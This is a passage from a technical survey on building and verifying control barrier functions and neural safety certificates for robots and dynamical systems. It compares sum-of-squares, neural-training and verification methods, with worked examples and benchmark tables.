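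Let z(x) be the list of all monomials of degree at most d. According to *Convex synthesis and verification of control-Lyapunov and barrier functions with input constraints* (2022), a polynomial of degree 2d is a sum of squares exactly when it equals z(x)ᵀMz(x) for some positive semidefinite matrix M, which means that wᵀMw ≥ 0 for every vector w. Take p = x⁴ − x² + 1 and z = (1, x, x²). The diagonal matrix with entries 1, −1 and 1 gives p but is not positive semidefinite. However, x · x and 1 · x² are the same monomial, so the matrix with rows

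(1, 0, −t), (0, 2t − 1, 0), (−t, 0, 1)

also gives p, whatever t is. It is positive semidefinite for t between ½ and 1, and t = 1 corresponds to p = (x² − 1)² + x². The search for such a matrix is a semidefinite program, a convex problem for which good solvers exist.

For a polynomial of degree 2d in n state variables, M has C(n+d, d) rows. A polynomial of degree 4 in 4 variables needs 15 rows. One of degree 8 in 12 variables needs 1,820 rows, which gives M about 1.66 million distinct entries. That is large, but a grid over the same 12 variables with 100 points per dimension would have 10²⁴ cells. The derivative condition often has a higher degree than h and so needs a larger matrix. If the dynamics are cubic and h has degree 4, dh/dt has degree 6, and its matrix needs 35 rows for 4 variables.

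### Writing the set conditions with multipliers

To prove that p ≥ 0 wherever b ≥ 0, one looks for a sum-of-squares polynomial r, called a multiplier, such that p − rb is also a sum of squares. Then p ≥ rb ≥ 0 wherever b ≥ 0.

Liu (2025), in *Reachable Sets for Control and Planning*, writes the conditions for a CBF in this way. Suppose there is one input with |u| ≤ u_max, and α(s) = as. The best input is u_max where L_g h ≥ 0 and −u_max where L_g h ≤ 0, so h is a CBF on the region h ≥ 0 if the following are sums of squares:

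c − rh

L_f h + L_g h u_max + ah − s₁L_g h − s₂h

L_f h − L_g h u_max + ah + s₃L_g h − s₄h

for some multipliers r, s₁, s₂, s₃ and s₄. The first condition puts the region inside the allowed set. (Liu's printed version swaps c and h, which would prove the opposite inclusion.) The other two give the CBF inequality, and a system with m inputs needs 2ᵐ of them.

The cart satisfies all three conditions when h = p − v²/(2u_max) is used at all velocities. With r = 1, the first expression is v²/(2u_max), which is a square. Since L_f h = v and L_g h = −v/u_max, the second expression is zero for s₁ = 0 and s₂ = a, and the third is zero for s₃ = 2u_max and s₄ = a. Zero is a sum of squares, so the proof is complete.

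The region p ≥ v²/(2u_max) is smaller than the largest safe set S*. With u_max = 1, it excludes a cart at p = 1 moving away from the wall at speed 4, which is safe. No polynomial describes S* exactly, because the boundary of S* follows the parabola for v < 0 and the line p = 0 for v ≥ 0, and a polynomial that changes sign across one half of a parabola also changes sign across the other half. On a bounded region, a polynomial of higher degree can approximate S* more closely.

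Low-degree polynomials restrict the shape of the forbidden region much more than high-degree ones. For example, a quadratic h that is negative on two discs of radius 2 centred at (0, 4) and (0, −4) also forbids either the gap between them or an unbounded region. The product of the quadratics that define each disc has degree 4 and describes both discs exactly.

The multipliers also have a limited degree. The Positivstellensatz guarantees that a more elaborate proof of this kind exists whenever the implication is true, but *SOS Construction of Compatible Control Lyapunov and Barrier Functions* (2023) points out that the theorem does not specify the degree. A failed search therefore doesn't show that the set is unsafe.

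### Alternating when unknowns multiply

If h is fixed, the unknown multipliers enter linearly and one semidefinite program finds them. If h is also unknown, products such as s₂h make the problem bilinear and no longer convex. *Synthesizing Min-Max Control Barrier Functions For Switched Affine Systems* (2025) describes these bilinear problems as hard to solve. The usual remedy is to alternate between solving for the multipliers with h fixed and solving for h with the multipliers fixed. *A Semi-Algebraic Framework for Verification and Synthesis of Control Barrier Functions* (2022) calls its version a heuristic, since the alternation can stop at a set that is only locally optimal.

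A series of quadratic approximations can also tackle the nonconvex problem directly. *On the Practical Implementation of a Sequential Quadratic Programming Algorithm* (2026) does this for a satellite with limited inputs. It searches for a CBF, a controller and a stability certificate together, in a problem with 1,756 constraints and 9,404 unknowns.

Liu starts with a very small ellipsoid around an equilibrium, obtained from a standard stabilising controller, and then alternates between two steps. The first fits an ellipsoid to the current set, and the second pushes the set's boundary outward from that ellipsoid. A constraint caps the value of h at the origin, because otherwise the solver could improve its objective by multiplying h by a constant, without changing the set.

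The method needs polynomial dynamics. For a planar quadrotor, Liu replaces the tilt angle with two variables, its sine and cosine, which brings the total to seven, and adds the equation sin² + cos² = 1. *Backup Control Barrier Function Synthesis using Sum-of-Squares Reachability* (2026) also allows polynomial approximations of the dynamics. A proof for the approximation applies to the real system only when combined with a bound on the approximation error.

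Liu's CBF for a quadrotor depends on a running estimate of the drag, which is known only within a range. In 200 simulated trials, the quadrotor stayed in its safe set although the nominal controller was steering it out. On a path that crossed two walls, its tracking error was 55% lower than with a CBF designed for the worst-case drag. Liu had to adapt the method used to build the worst-case CBF because it had never handled seven variables, and six hours of optimisation may not have produced the best CBF the method can find.

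### The loss for a neural certificate

A neural network h_θ can describe more shapes than a polynomial of low degree, and the dynamics need not be polynomial. According to *Neural Proofs for Sound Verification and Control of Complex Systems* (2025), a learner guesses a certificate and a verifier tests the guess on the whole domain. The learner lowers a loss that measures how far h_θ is from satisfying the conditions. Write [y]₊ for the larger of y and 0, and ε for a small positive number. A typical loss adds up four terms, each averaged over sampled states:

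- on starting states, [ε − h(x)]₊
- on failure states, [ε + h(x)]₊
- on states in and around the set, [ε − max over u of dh/dt − α(h(x))]₊
- a size term, such as 1/(1 + exp(h(x))).

The first two terms give h the right sign. Applying the first to every allowed state would be a mistake. With u_max = 1, the cart at p = 4 and v = −4 is allowed but bound to hit the wall, so no valid h can be nonnegative there. When training a CBF, one can leave out the first term and let the size term determine how far the set extends.

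The maximum in the third term again lies at the input limits. For the cart with u_max = 1 and the candidate h = p + v, the largest achievable dh/dt on the boundary v = −p is 1 − p. Ignoring ε, the term is zero up to p = 1 and reaches 3 at p = 4.

The size term decreases as h increases and is steepest near h = 0, so it mainly pushes the boundary outward. Without such a term, training may shrink the set until it is empty, because an empty set contains no state from which the system could fail.

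### Retraining on counterexamples

A loss of zero on the samples does not guarantee that the conditions hold at the states between them. If all the samples for the cart had p ≤ 1, the invalid candidate p + v would have zero loss. Counterexample-guided training therefore adds a checker, which searches for a state that violates one of the conditions. The learner trains on any such state, and the loop repeats until the checker proves that none exists.

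*Automated and Formal Synthesis of Neural Barrier Certificates for Dynamical Models* (2020) checks candidate certificates with an SMT solver, a program that decides whether logical formulas containing arithmetic can be true. A certificate that passes is proved correct, but the loop may never end. *A General Framework for Verification and Control of Dynamical Models* adds that the SMT solver dReal sometimes returns spurious counterexamples, which take extra time but do not invalidate the certificates it accepts.

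Single points can also guide training poorly in a large state space. *Enumeration-Guided Training of Neural Hamilton-Jacobi Safety Certificates* (2026) returns whole regions of violating states. Training converged much faster than with single points on all its benchmarks, and it produced certificates for complex tasks where single points had failed. *k-Inductive Neural Barrier Certificates for Unknown Nonlinear Dynamics* (2026) runs the loop without a known model, using dynamics derived from one recorded trajectory. It also relaxes the discrete-time condition by evaluating h over k steps together, which yields certificates in cases where the one-step condition yields none.

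Liu trains a neural CBF for systems too large for the polynomial method, but does not prove that the CBF is valid. The checker uses a gradient search that starts from random states on the boundary and moves along it toward states where even the best permitted input does worst. It then passes the worst states to the learner in batches. The test system is a quadcopter balancing a pendulum, with 10 state variables and 4 limited inputs. Training took about two hours on one graphics card.

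Some permitted input kept the system in the network's set at 99.0% of randomly sampled boundary states, compared with 78.7% for a hand-designed CBF with tuned parameters. However, the hand-designed CBF's set was 54 times as large as the network's. Model predictive control, the third method compared, repeatedly plans a short trajectory and applies its first input. It was about as safe as the network, but from a set only 8% as large as the network's. The network is still a candidate in Kim's terms, because about 1% of its boundary states have no valid input. The network also trained successfully only after a change of state variables.

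### Set-based training

If the loss itself covered every state, the separate check would be unnecessary. Kranzlmüller, Koller and colleagues (2026), in *Set-Based Training of Neural Barrier Certificates for Safety Verification of Dynamical Systems*, achieve this by passing whole sets through the network. (A related option, which *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN* (2026) describes, is to train on the bounds that a verifier computes.)

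The method represents a set as a zonotope, which consists of all points c + Gβ whose coefficients β lie between −1 and 1. A linear layer maps a zonotope exactly onto another zonotope. At a nonlinear layer, the method computes a zonotope that contains the true output, so the final bounds always hold, though they may be loose.

The cart with controller u = −v shows why the shared coefficients help. Let v lie between −2 and 0, so v = −1 + β. The candidate h = p + v has the rate of change v − v. Interval arithmetic treats the two terms as unrelated and gives a range from −2 to 2, but the zonotope gives exactly 0. (The method would still reject this h, because it requires a strictly positive rate on the boundary.)

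With positive values meaning allowed, the loss has three parts:

- the amount by which the lower bound of h on the starting set falls below zero
- the amount by which the upper bound of h on the failure set rises above −ε
- the amount by which the lower bound of dh/dt on the boundary falls below ε.

The boundary h = 0 moves during training, so each round encloses it again by splitting the state space into pieces and discarding those that cannot contain a zero of h. Training ends when the loss reaches zero, which proves that all three conditions hold everywhere.

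Kranzlmüller and colleagues ran 13 benchmarks with two to nine state variables, each from ten random initialisations, and all 130 runs succeeded. The average time per benchmark ranged from 0.5 to 19 seconds on a laptop. The table compares some of these times with FOSSIL, which uses the counterexample loop, and PRoTECT, which uses sums of squares.

| Benchmark | Variables | Dynamics | Boundary | Set-based | FOSSIL | PRoTECT |
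|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Peruffo | 6 | linear | flat | 3.1 s | 12.2 s (70% solved) | 7.7 s |
| Peruffo | 8 | linear | flat | 1.0 s | 47.7 s (80% solved) | 67.8 s |
| Ratschan | 9 | nonpolynomial | flat | 1.1 s | 1.6 s | not applicable |
| Lyapunov | 3 | polynomial | curved | 2.1 s | 0.5 s | 16.9 s |
| Darboux | 2 | polynomial | curved | 5.2 s | 5.7 s (90% solved) | failed |
| Exponential | 2 | nonpolynomial | curved | 19.0 s | 0.1 s | not applicable |

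The "Boundary" column refers to the set-based certificates. FOSSIL was faster on four of the 13 benchmarks, including Exponential, where it was more than 100 times faster. On every benchmark with four or more variables, the network was a single linear layer, so h = 0 was a plane. These results show that the method finds a separating plane quickly in nine dimensions when one exists. The benchmarks did not test curved boundaries above three dimensions, where the enclosure may need many more pieces. For instance, cutting each of eight dimensions into four parts gives 65,536 boxes.

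### Complex constraints under input limits

The benchmarks above have no free input. Manda and colleagues train a CBF for systems with limited inputs and many combined constraints. They first merge the constraints into one smooth margin c̲ that never exceeds the exact margin c. The candidate is

h_θ(x) = c̲(x) − δ_θ(x),

where δ_θ is a network whose last layer allows only positive outputs. Since h_θ can never exceed c̲, the claimed set excludes every forbidden state even before training, and the network only has to learn which allowed states to give up.

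The loss combines the squared residual of a Hamilton-Jacobi equation, which favours the largest safe set, with a penalty for violating the CBF inequality. The table shows the average violation and the share of the smoothed allowed set that each method classifies as safe, for a cart and a seven-variable aircraft model.

| Training method | Cart: violation | Cart: share | Aircraft: violation | Aircraft: share |
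|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residual and CBF penalty | 0.011 | 62% | 0.081 | 70% |
| CBF penalty alone | 0.0001 | 0% | 0.0003 | 0.001% |
| Counterexamples | 0.177 | 100% | 0.240 | 58% |
| DeepReach | 0.195 | 98% | 0.500 | 95% |

The second row shows the result without a size term. A share near 100% is not a good result either, because a cart moving fast close to an obstacle cannot be safe. The third row is the method from Liu's thesis, refitted to the c̲ − δ_θ form. On the cart it gave up no states, although Liu reports a set with 95% of the largest possible volume on a small cart-and-pole system. The difference may come from the refitting. Manda and colleagues name the lack of guarantees as a key limitation.

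### Certificates that depend on what the robot sees

A robot in an unknown building can't train a new certificate for every room. In *ORN-CBF*, Derajić, Bernhard and Hönig (2025) train one large network that takes a local map of obstacles as input and outputs the weights of a small network. The small network computes a nonnegative residual r, and the CBF is the signed distance to the mapped obstacles minus r. The large network runs once per map, and the safety filter evaluates the small one 200 times a second.

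A grid solver computed the value functions used as training targets. For a ground robot with three state variables, computing them for 20,000 maps took 1.2 hours, and training took another 0.5 hours. For a quadcopter with four state variables, computing them for 16,000 maps took 16.3 hours, and training took another 2.9 hours.

The method treats the map as fixed between updates, so an obstacle that appears at the edge of a new map must still be avoidable. The quadcopter detects obstacles within 3 metres in each direction, flies at up to 2 m/s along each axis and brakes at 1 m/s². At top speed it needs 2 metres to stop and travels another 0.4 metres between map updates, which occur 5 times per second. That leaves 0.6 metres for its own size and any delays. The method does not cover obstacles that emerge from behind others, which can first appear much closer.

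On a real ground robot, the filter succeeded in all 10 runs, compared with 7 for the best of three predictive controllers. Ten successes are compatible with a failure rate of up to 26%. A simpler variant that learned the whole value function instead of the residual also succeeded in all 10, so these runs don't show a benefit from learning the residual.

For moving obstacles, *CN-CBF* (Derajić, Bernhard and Hönig, 2026) computes a value function for the robot and a single pedestrian from their relative position and motion. It treats the pedestrian as the worst-case disturbance, within an assumed limit on turning. For a ground robot, computing the value function on a grid took about 10 seconds, and training the network took 5.5 minutes. The filter evaluates the same small network for each pedestrian and combines the values with a smooth minimum.

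The smooth minimum makes the filter more cautious in crowds. Derajić and colleagues set its sharpness to 4, so with 15 pedestrians it can be up to ln(15)/4 ≈ 0.68 metres below the true minimum. But combining separate values for each pedestrian can also be too optimistic. If two pedestrians approach from opposite sides, a robot may be able to escape either one but not both, so each value is positive although the robot is trapped. Derajić and colleagues suspect that this kind of error is the main reason success rates fell as the crowd grew. Their method still beat the strongest baseline by up to 18% in simulation. They state that the residual form doesn't certify the CBF condition or safety under model and perception errors.

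### How the routes compare

| Route | Dynamics | Largest system above | Source of conservatism | Proved at the end |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sums of squares | polynomial | 7 variables | degree of h and multipliers | all conditions |
| Network with SMT checker | any the solver supports | 9 | needs to cover only the starting states | all conditions, if the loop ends |
| Set-based training | nonlinear, no free input | 9 with a flat boundary, 3 with a curved one | loose bounds | all conditions, at zero loss |
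| Network with gradient-search checker | control-affine | 10 | imperfect size term | no forbidden state in the set |
| Hamilton-Jacobi residual loss | control-affine | 7 | smoothing, training error | no forbidden state in the set |
| Observation-conditioned or composite | small enough for a grid | 4 | smooth minimum, training error | no observed failure state in the set |

The last three routes prove only containment, which follows from the form of h and would hold even for an untrained network. Their evidence for the harder claim, that some permitted input always keeps the system in the set, comes only from samples.

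Even the first three proofs depend on accurate arithmetic. Kranzlmüller and colleagues object that optimisation-based methods such as sums of squares are numerical, so a solver may accept a matrix M that is only approximately positive semidefinite. Rounding errors can also affect set-based bounds unless the software rounds outward.

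## Checking a proposed certificate

Most neural candidates still need a proof after training. For a system with six state variables, a million samples are equivalent to a grid with only ten points along each axis. A verifier has to cover every state or find one where the candidate fails.

### What a verifier has to prove

Vertovec, Mathiesen and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Verification of Neural Control Barrier Functions Using Linear Bound Propagation*, state the task for a CBF as two conditions:

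h(x) < 0 for every x in the failure set F,

max over u in U of dh/dt ≥ −α(h(x)) for every x with h(x) ≥ 0.

The first condition is that the region where h is nonnegative lies inside the allowed set, and the second is the CBF inequality. For a barrier certificate, the controller is already fixed, so the inequality has no maximum over control inputs, but h must also be nonnegative at every starting state.

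One can check the second condition throughout the region for a chosen α, as Vertovec and colleagues do with α(s) = s, or only on the boundary, where it reduces to Nagumo's condition. The boundary check accepts more candidates. For example, the half-line x ≥ 0 is invariant for dx/dt = −2x, and h = x passes the boundary check, but h falls at the rate 2h and so fails the full check with α(s) = s. But a candidate that passes throughout the region gives an inequality that a safety filter can enforce directly, while after a boundary check one must still find α.

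### Flat pieces and corners

Many neural certificates use the ReLU function max(0, z). A ReLU neuron is either off and outputs zero, or on and outputs its input unchanged. The network divides the state space into flat-sided linear regions. Within each region no neuron switches, so the network is an affine function w · x + b. The boundary h = 0 is flat within each region it crosses, forming a line segment in two dimensions and a polygon in three.

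Four ReLU neurons are enough to represent h(x) = 1 − |x₁| − |x₂|, because |x₁| = max(0, x₁) + max(0, −x₁), and likewise for |x₂|. The linear regions are the four quadrants, and the set h ≥ 0 is a diamond with corners at (1, 0), (0, 1), (−1, 0) and (0, −1). On the boundary, the gradient is (1, −1) just left of the top corner and (−1, −1) just right of it, so it does not exist at the corner.

Zhang, Vorobeychik and colleagues (2023), in *Exact Verification of ReLU Neural Control Barrier Functions*, use this diamond to show what can go wrong at such points. Their system is

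dx₁/dt = x₁ + u, dx₂/dt = −x₁ + 5x₂

with unlimited input u. On all four edges the gradient has a component that u can influence, so every boundary point that has a gradient passes the test. But at the top corner the velocity is (u, 5), which points upwards whatever u is. On the upper right edge the test requires u ≤ −5x₂. If the controller chooses u = −5x₂, the state slides up the edge to the corner and leaves the set there.

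The problem extends beyond the corner to 64% of the diamond's area, where every state must eventually leave the diamond. Once x₂ exceeds 1/5, it keeps rising as long as |x₁| ≤ 1, so the state cannot stay inside. Likewise, once x₂ is below −1/5, it keeps falling until the state leaves.

We can detect the problem using the tangent cone from Nagumo's theorem. At the top corner, the cone consists of the directions w with w₂ ≤ −|w₁|, so it excludes (u, 5) for every u.

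Corners that point into the set behave differently. The square obstacle with a corner at (2, 6) is an example. The tangent cone there excludes only the directions that lead into the square, so it contains (−1, 1), which points up and to the left. If the closed loop has this velocity at the corner, then by continuity it has almost the same velocity at (2, 5.99), on the right side of the square, where that velocity carries the robot into the obstacle. So for a Lipschitz closed loop, the velocity at a corner must satisfy the condition for every flat piece that meets there. The directions that satisfy all these conditions form a smaller cone, the Clarke tangent cone, which at this corner requires w₁ ≥ 0 and w₂ ≥ 0.

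Ren and colleagues base their verifier on this fact. If each flat piece passes the test, including at its edges, the corners don't need separate tests. This shortcut works only when the controller is fixed, because with a free input, neighbouring pieces can each pass with a different u, as they do in the diamond.

### SMT solvers

The SMT solvers from the counterexample loop can also check a finished candidate. For polynomial dynamics, Z3 can in principle determine whether the candidate is valid. For dynamics with sines or exponentials, Ren and colleagues use dReal, which may return spurious counterexamples.

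These solvers handle only small networks. In the 2023 tests by Zhang and colleagues, dReal verified a certificate with 32 neurons in 1.27 seconds for Darboux, a polynomial benchmark with two state variables. With 64 neurons, it had not finished after three hours. Z3 finished on only one of the 14 Darboux networks, a network with two layers of ten neurons. One likely reason is the number of cases, since 64 neurons have 2⁶⁴ on-off patterns. Most of these patterns cannot occur, because 64 lines cut the plane into at most 2,081 regions. The boundary of the 64-neuron network crossed only 47 regions.

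In these tests the solvers also needed an explicit formula for the controller, which can lead them to reject a valid CBF. For an aircraft avoiding a tree trunk, dReal rejected a candidate at a state where the nominal controller made h fall at a rate of 1.30. With zero input, h would have risen slightly there. The nominal controller caused the rejection, and a safety filter could have corrected its input.

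### Following the boundary piece by piece

The 2023 method of Zhang and colleagues works directly with the flat pieces. It divides the state space into boxes and keeps those where h might be zero. In each remaining box, it lists the neurons that could switch and uses linear programs to find which on-off patterns occur on the boundary. It then solves an optimisation problem for each piece and for each combination of pieces that meet. This took 2.0 seconds for the 64-neuron network that dReal could not handle, and 108 seconds for a network with 1,024 neurons. For a system with three state variables and a network with two layers of 64 neurons, it took 3.3 hours, nearly all of it spent listing the 6,545 regions on the boundary.

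*SEEV* (Zhang, Gao and colleagues, 2024) traces the boundary where h = 0 instead of using boxes. It draws a line from a starting state to a failure state and finds where h crosses zero. From there it switches one neuron at a time and uses a linear program to test whether the neighbouring region also contains part of the boundary. Repeating this step finds the whole connected boundary. The method also tries faster tests before exact ones. For example, if h rises under zero input on every piece at a corner, u = 0 satisfies the condition there, so that corner needs no exact test.

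| System | Variables | Hidden layers | Boundary pieces | SEEV | 2023 method | dReal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Darboux | 2 | 2 × 256 | 15 | 2.5 s | 315 s | over 3 h |
| Darboux | 2 | 2 × 512 | 15 | 3.3 s | 631 s | over 3 h |
| Aircraft and tree | 3 | 4 × 16 | 136 | 0.65 s | 36.7 s | over 3 h |
| Aircraft and tree | 3 | 1 × 128 | 5,778 | 20.6 s | 207 s | over 3 h |
| Spacecraft | 6 | 4 × 8 | 4,918 | 60.1 s | 299 s | not applicable |
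| High-order linear benchmark | 8 | 4 × 16 | 3,984 | 22.4 s | over 3 h | over 3 h |

The eight-variable result is the most striking because the older method must search boxes throughout an eight-dimensional space, while SEEV follows only the boundary. The networks have only 16 neurons per layer.

### Refuting a certificate as well as proving it

A verifier that tests a stricter condition than necessary can prove a certificate valid, but a valid certificate may still fail the test. The condition in Ren and colleagues is necessary and sufficient, so one state that violates it proves the certificate invalid. Their method also requires fewer tests at corners, where linear regions meet. Ten regions that meet at a point form 1,023 combinations, but the method tests at most ten pieces.

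Their program also traces the boundary from region to region. It then minimises w · f(x), the rate of change of h, on each piece of the boundary. A negative value refutes the certificate. If the optimiser finds none and the dynamics are linear, the proof is complete because the minimum is exact. For nonlinear dynamics, the optimiser may have missed the true minimum, so dReal has to confirm the result.

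They tested 24 trained certificates for four systems without free inputs. Seventeen were valid and seven were not. The 2023 method could confirm only five of them, and on the rest it either gave no answer or ran out of memory. The table shows a selection.

| System | Variables | Hidden layers | Boundary pieces | Total time | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arch3 | 2 | 32 | 48 | 3.9 s | valid |
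| Complex | 3 | 32 | 168 | 5.3 s | valid |
| Linear4d | 4 | 32 | 1,204 | 88 s | valid |
| Complex | 3 | 96, 96 | 15,558 | 5.5 h | valid |
| Linear4d | 4 | 24, 24 | 11,522 | 6.3 h | invalid |
| Decay | 6 | 20 | 7,087 | 5.5 h | valid |
| Decay | 6 | 12, 12 | 7,728 | 8.6 h | invalid |

The search for the last certificate's pieces took almost all of the 8.6 hours, and the test that refuted the certificate took 13 seconds. Testing each piece as soon as the search finds it could therefore refute many certificates much earlier.

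An invalid certificate doesn't mean that the system is unsafe. In Decay, each variable obeys dxᵢ/dt = −xᵢ(1 + |x|²), so every trajectory heads straight for the origin. The starting states form a small ball around the origin and the failure set is far away, so the system is obviously safe. Two of the four certificates for it are nevertheless invalid. On a flat piece where w · x + b = 0, the rate of change of h is (1 + |x|²)b, so the piece passes exactly when b ≥ 0. Geometrically, the straight line from any boundary point to the origin must stay inside the set, and a single dent that breaks this rule invalidates the certificate. (The program does not know this shortcut, and dReal spent 725 seconds on the 7,087 pieces of the 20-neuron certificate.)

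### Bounding the conditions region by region

Piecewise enumeration works only for piecewise linear networks. Vertovec and colleagues allow smooth activation functions, such as the hyperbolic tangent, and replace the exact conditions with linear bounds. In a small region of the state space, each neuron's input stays within some interval, and the method bounds the activation function over that interval between two straight lines. Passing these lines through the network layer by layer gives an affine lower bound and an affine upper bound on h in that region.

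The gradient of h needs bounds too, and these involve products of uncertain quantities. If a ≥ a_min and b ≥ b_min, then (a − a_min)(b − b_min) is nonnegative, so

ab ≥ a_min b + b_min a − a_min b_min.

The right side is linear in a and b. This bound is one half of the McCormick relaxation, and an analogous inequality uses the upper limits. The method also bounds f and g above and below by linear functions, using a first-order Taylor expansion with an error bound. Together, these steps give an affine lower bound on dh/dt + α(h) that already accounts for the best permitted input.

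In the plane, the regions are triangles. An affine function takes its lowest value on a triangle at one of the corners, so if the affine lower bound is nonnegative at all three corners, the condition holds throughout the triangle. If the upper bounds prove a violation, the candidate is invalid. Otherwise, the method splits the triangle across its longest edge and repeats the check on each half. In higher dimensions, simplices such as tetrahedra replace triangles.

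Splitting helps because the bounds tighten quickly. Between 0 and 1, the hyperbolic tangent lies above the chord and below the tangent line at the midpoint, and these lines are at most 0.094 apart. Halving the interval and drawing new lines for each half reduces the largest gap to 0.024.

The method certified all six networks in the tests, on systems with two to four state variables. Certifying two networks, each with two layers of 64 neurons, took 1.7 and 5.8 seconds, compared with 635 and 1,820 seconds using dReal. The largest network, with layers of 128, 256 and 128 neurons, took 145 seconds, and dReal timed out on it. The new method is faster partly because it runs on a graphics card, which processes many regions in parallel, although the tests used a modest GTX 1060 with 6 gigabytes of memory.

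Bounds are hard to use where a condition holds with no margin. On the curved boundary of the cart's largest safe set, for example, even full braking only keeps h constant, so dh/dt + α(h) is exactly zero and any looseness makes the lower bound negative. The method may never reach a decision there, however often it splits the region. A slightly smaller set can be much easier to verify. A candidate that assumes only 90% of the braking power leaves some margin while the cart is moving. At v = −4 on its boundary, full braking makes h rise at a rate of 0.44.

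### How shape affects the cost

In tests by Ren and colleagues, the number of boundary pieces in a certificate rose with state dimension, though the systems tested also differed. Certificates with one layer of 32 neurons had 48 pieces in two dimensions, 168 in three and 1,204 in four. The maximum number of regions grows even faster, from 529 when 32 lines cut the plane to 41,449 when 32 hyperplanes cut four-dimensional space. In their 2023 paper, Zhang and colleagues also found that dimension mattered more than any other factor.

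**Pieces that cross the boundary (measured).** Finding these pieces usually takes most of the time. The number of neurons does not determine how many there are. The Darboux network with two layers of 512 neurons had 15 boundary pieces in the SEEV tests, while one with the same layers had 1,150 in the 2023 tests. Training can reduce the number. Zhang and colleagues add a penalty to the loss when nearby samples close to the boundary have different on-off patterns. In the spacecraft network with four layers of eight neurons, this reduced the count from 6,371 to 627 without shrinking the share of the allowed set that the certificate covers. In a small network for the aircraft, the count fell from 40 to 13, but the certificate covered about 6% less.

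**Corners (measured in one system).** For the larger spacecraft network in the SEEV table, checking corners took 14.3 of the 60.1 seconds. In the aircraft, Darboux and eight-variable cases, the quick tests settled the corners in negligible time. The worst case takes much longer, because each additional region at a corner doubles the number of combinations for a method that tests them all.

Vertovec and colleagues found that their method split regions most finely where margins were small, meaning that h or the CBF condition was close to zero. Of two networks that each had two layers of 64, one needed about 1,400 regions and the other needed 3 million and took 36 minutes. The networks belonged to different systems, so this comparison does not separate the effect of small margins from that of dimension.

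**Thin parts (inferred).** If a safe set contains a passage 0.1 units wide, a method based on bounds needs regions of about that size to distinguish the passage from its walls. In the plane, covering a passage one unit long takes about ten such regions. In four dimensions, covering a layer of the same thickness that extends one unit in the other three directions takes about 1,000. Enumeration should be less affected, because a long thin passage with straight sides may consist of only a few pieces.

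**Disconnected parts (inferred from how the methods search).** A method that traces the boundary from one starting point finds only the part connected to that point. For the point robot with two discs, the boundary of the allowed set is two separate circles, so the search must start once at each disc. The completeness theorem of Ren and colleagues assumes a connected boundary for this reason, and SEEV, by Zhang and colleagues, repeats the search for each part.

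Some missed parts of the boundary are harmless. If h is negative in a small pocket that contains no failure state, the set remains invariant when the pocket is filled in, as long as the outer boundary passes the check. Missing a separate region where h ≥ 0 is more serious if a safety filter later treats every state with h ≥ 0 as safe. The proof covers only trajectories from the known starting set, so it doesn't guarantee the safety of a robot that starts in the missed region.

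### Repairing a certificate when a new obstacle appears

A proof holds only for the failure set it was written for. If someone leaves a machine on a robot's usual route, the old certificate may be nonnegative on states that are now failures. Lv, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Ensuring Deployment-Time Safety of Neural Network Controlled Systems via Localized Certificate Repair*, change the certificate only in a box around the new obstacle and keep the original certificate and controller everywhere else. They work in discrete time with a neural controller, and their sign convention is the opposite of the one used here.

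The repair has up to three stages:

1. The method takes an existing certificate network and changes only its last layer. With the earlier layers fixed, h is a weighted sum of known features, so the conditions are linear in the weights and a linear program can find them.
2. If no weights work, the method also adjusts the controller inside the box, using the remaining violation as the training loss, and solves the linear program again after each adjustment.
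3. If that fails too, it retrains both the controller and the certificate inside the box.

The linear program can impose conditions only at finitely many grid points, but Lipschitz constants make it possible to prove that they hold throughout the box. Suppose an expression that must be nonnegative changes by at most L per unit of distance, and every state in the box is within η of a grid point. If the expression is at least Lη at every grid point, it is nonnegative everywhere in the box. The drawback is again the number of points. Lv and colleagues measure distance as the sum of the absolute differences in each coordinate, so η = 0.01 in a box of side 1 requires 10,000 points with two variables and 1.6 billion with four.

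The method must also check the two certificates together. It uses reachability analysis to find the states from which the system can enter or leave the box, and checks that no step into or out of the box takes the combined certificate from a nonnegative to a negative value.

The table compares total repair time with the time to retrain everything. Retraining did not finish within two hours for any second or third obstacle.

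| Benchmark | Retraining, first obstacle | Repair, first obstacle | Repair, second obstacle | Repair, third obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| B1 | 1,516 s | 68 s | 14 s | 14 s |
| B2 | 1,310 s | 50 s | 54 s | 11 s |
| Mountain Car | 1,114 s | 322 s | 29 s | 29 s |
| Pendulum | failed | 932 s | 83 s | 86 s |

Lv and colleagues report that repair was on average 17.3 times as fast as retraining. That average covers only the three cases in which retraining succeeded, where repair was about 22, 26 and 3.5 times as fast. The first repair in Mountain Car and Pendulum needed all three stages, but later repairs could start from the repaired certificate and needed only the first stage. After five obstacles, the average reward was 16.2% lower than with the original controller.

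The size of the box also affects whether the repair succeeds and how long it takes. In Mountain Car, a box at 60% of the default size left too little room, and the repair failed. At 80% and 100%, the linear program was enough and took 8 and 12 seconds. At 120% the repair took 95 seconds, and at 140% it required retraining. Until the repair is complete, the robot has no valid certificate near the obstacle, so it must be able to wait or stay away. The method therefore suits obstacles that will remain in place, but not sudden ones such as a pedestrian stepping into the road.

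### Bounding the error rate instead of proving its absence

When a system is too large for any of these proofs, statistics can still limit how often a certificate is wrong, but the result depends heavily on what the samples measure. In the diamond example, only the top and bottom corners violate the boundary condition. A random sample of boundary points, however large, would almost certainly miss both corners, so the candidate would pass even though trajectories from 64% of the diamond's states eventually leave it. Simulating complete trajectories reveals the problem quickly. If each run starts from a random state in the diamond and lasts long enough, the chance that five runs all stay inside is below 1%.

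Conformal prediction bounds the error of a learned function without assuming anything about the function's form. Suppose we measure how much a network overestimates safety in each of 99 calibration cases. If the next case is exchangeable with these, meaning that every ordering of the 100 cases is equally likely, its error is equally likely to take any rank from 1 to 100. The error is therefore at most the 95th smallest calibration error with at least 95% probability. Subtracting that amount from the network's output gives a value that has at most a 5% chance of being too high for the next case.

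Successive states of one trajectory are not exchangeable, as Huriot, Tabbara and Sibai (2026), in *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference*, point out. They use an adaptive version, which adjusts its allowance for error while the system runs. With a target error rate r, the rate used at step t changes by

r(t+1) = r(t) + λ(r − e(t)),

where e(t) is 1 if the last error exceeded the allowance and 0 otherwise. After such an error the rate falls and the allowance grows, and after a good step the rate rises slightly. Since r(t) can never move far outside the interval from 0 to 1, the errors have to average out to r. After T steps, the average differs from r by at most

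(max(r(1), 1 − r(1)) + λ)/(λT).

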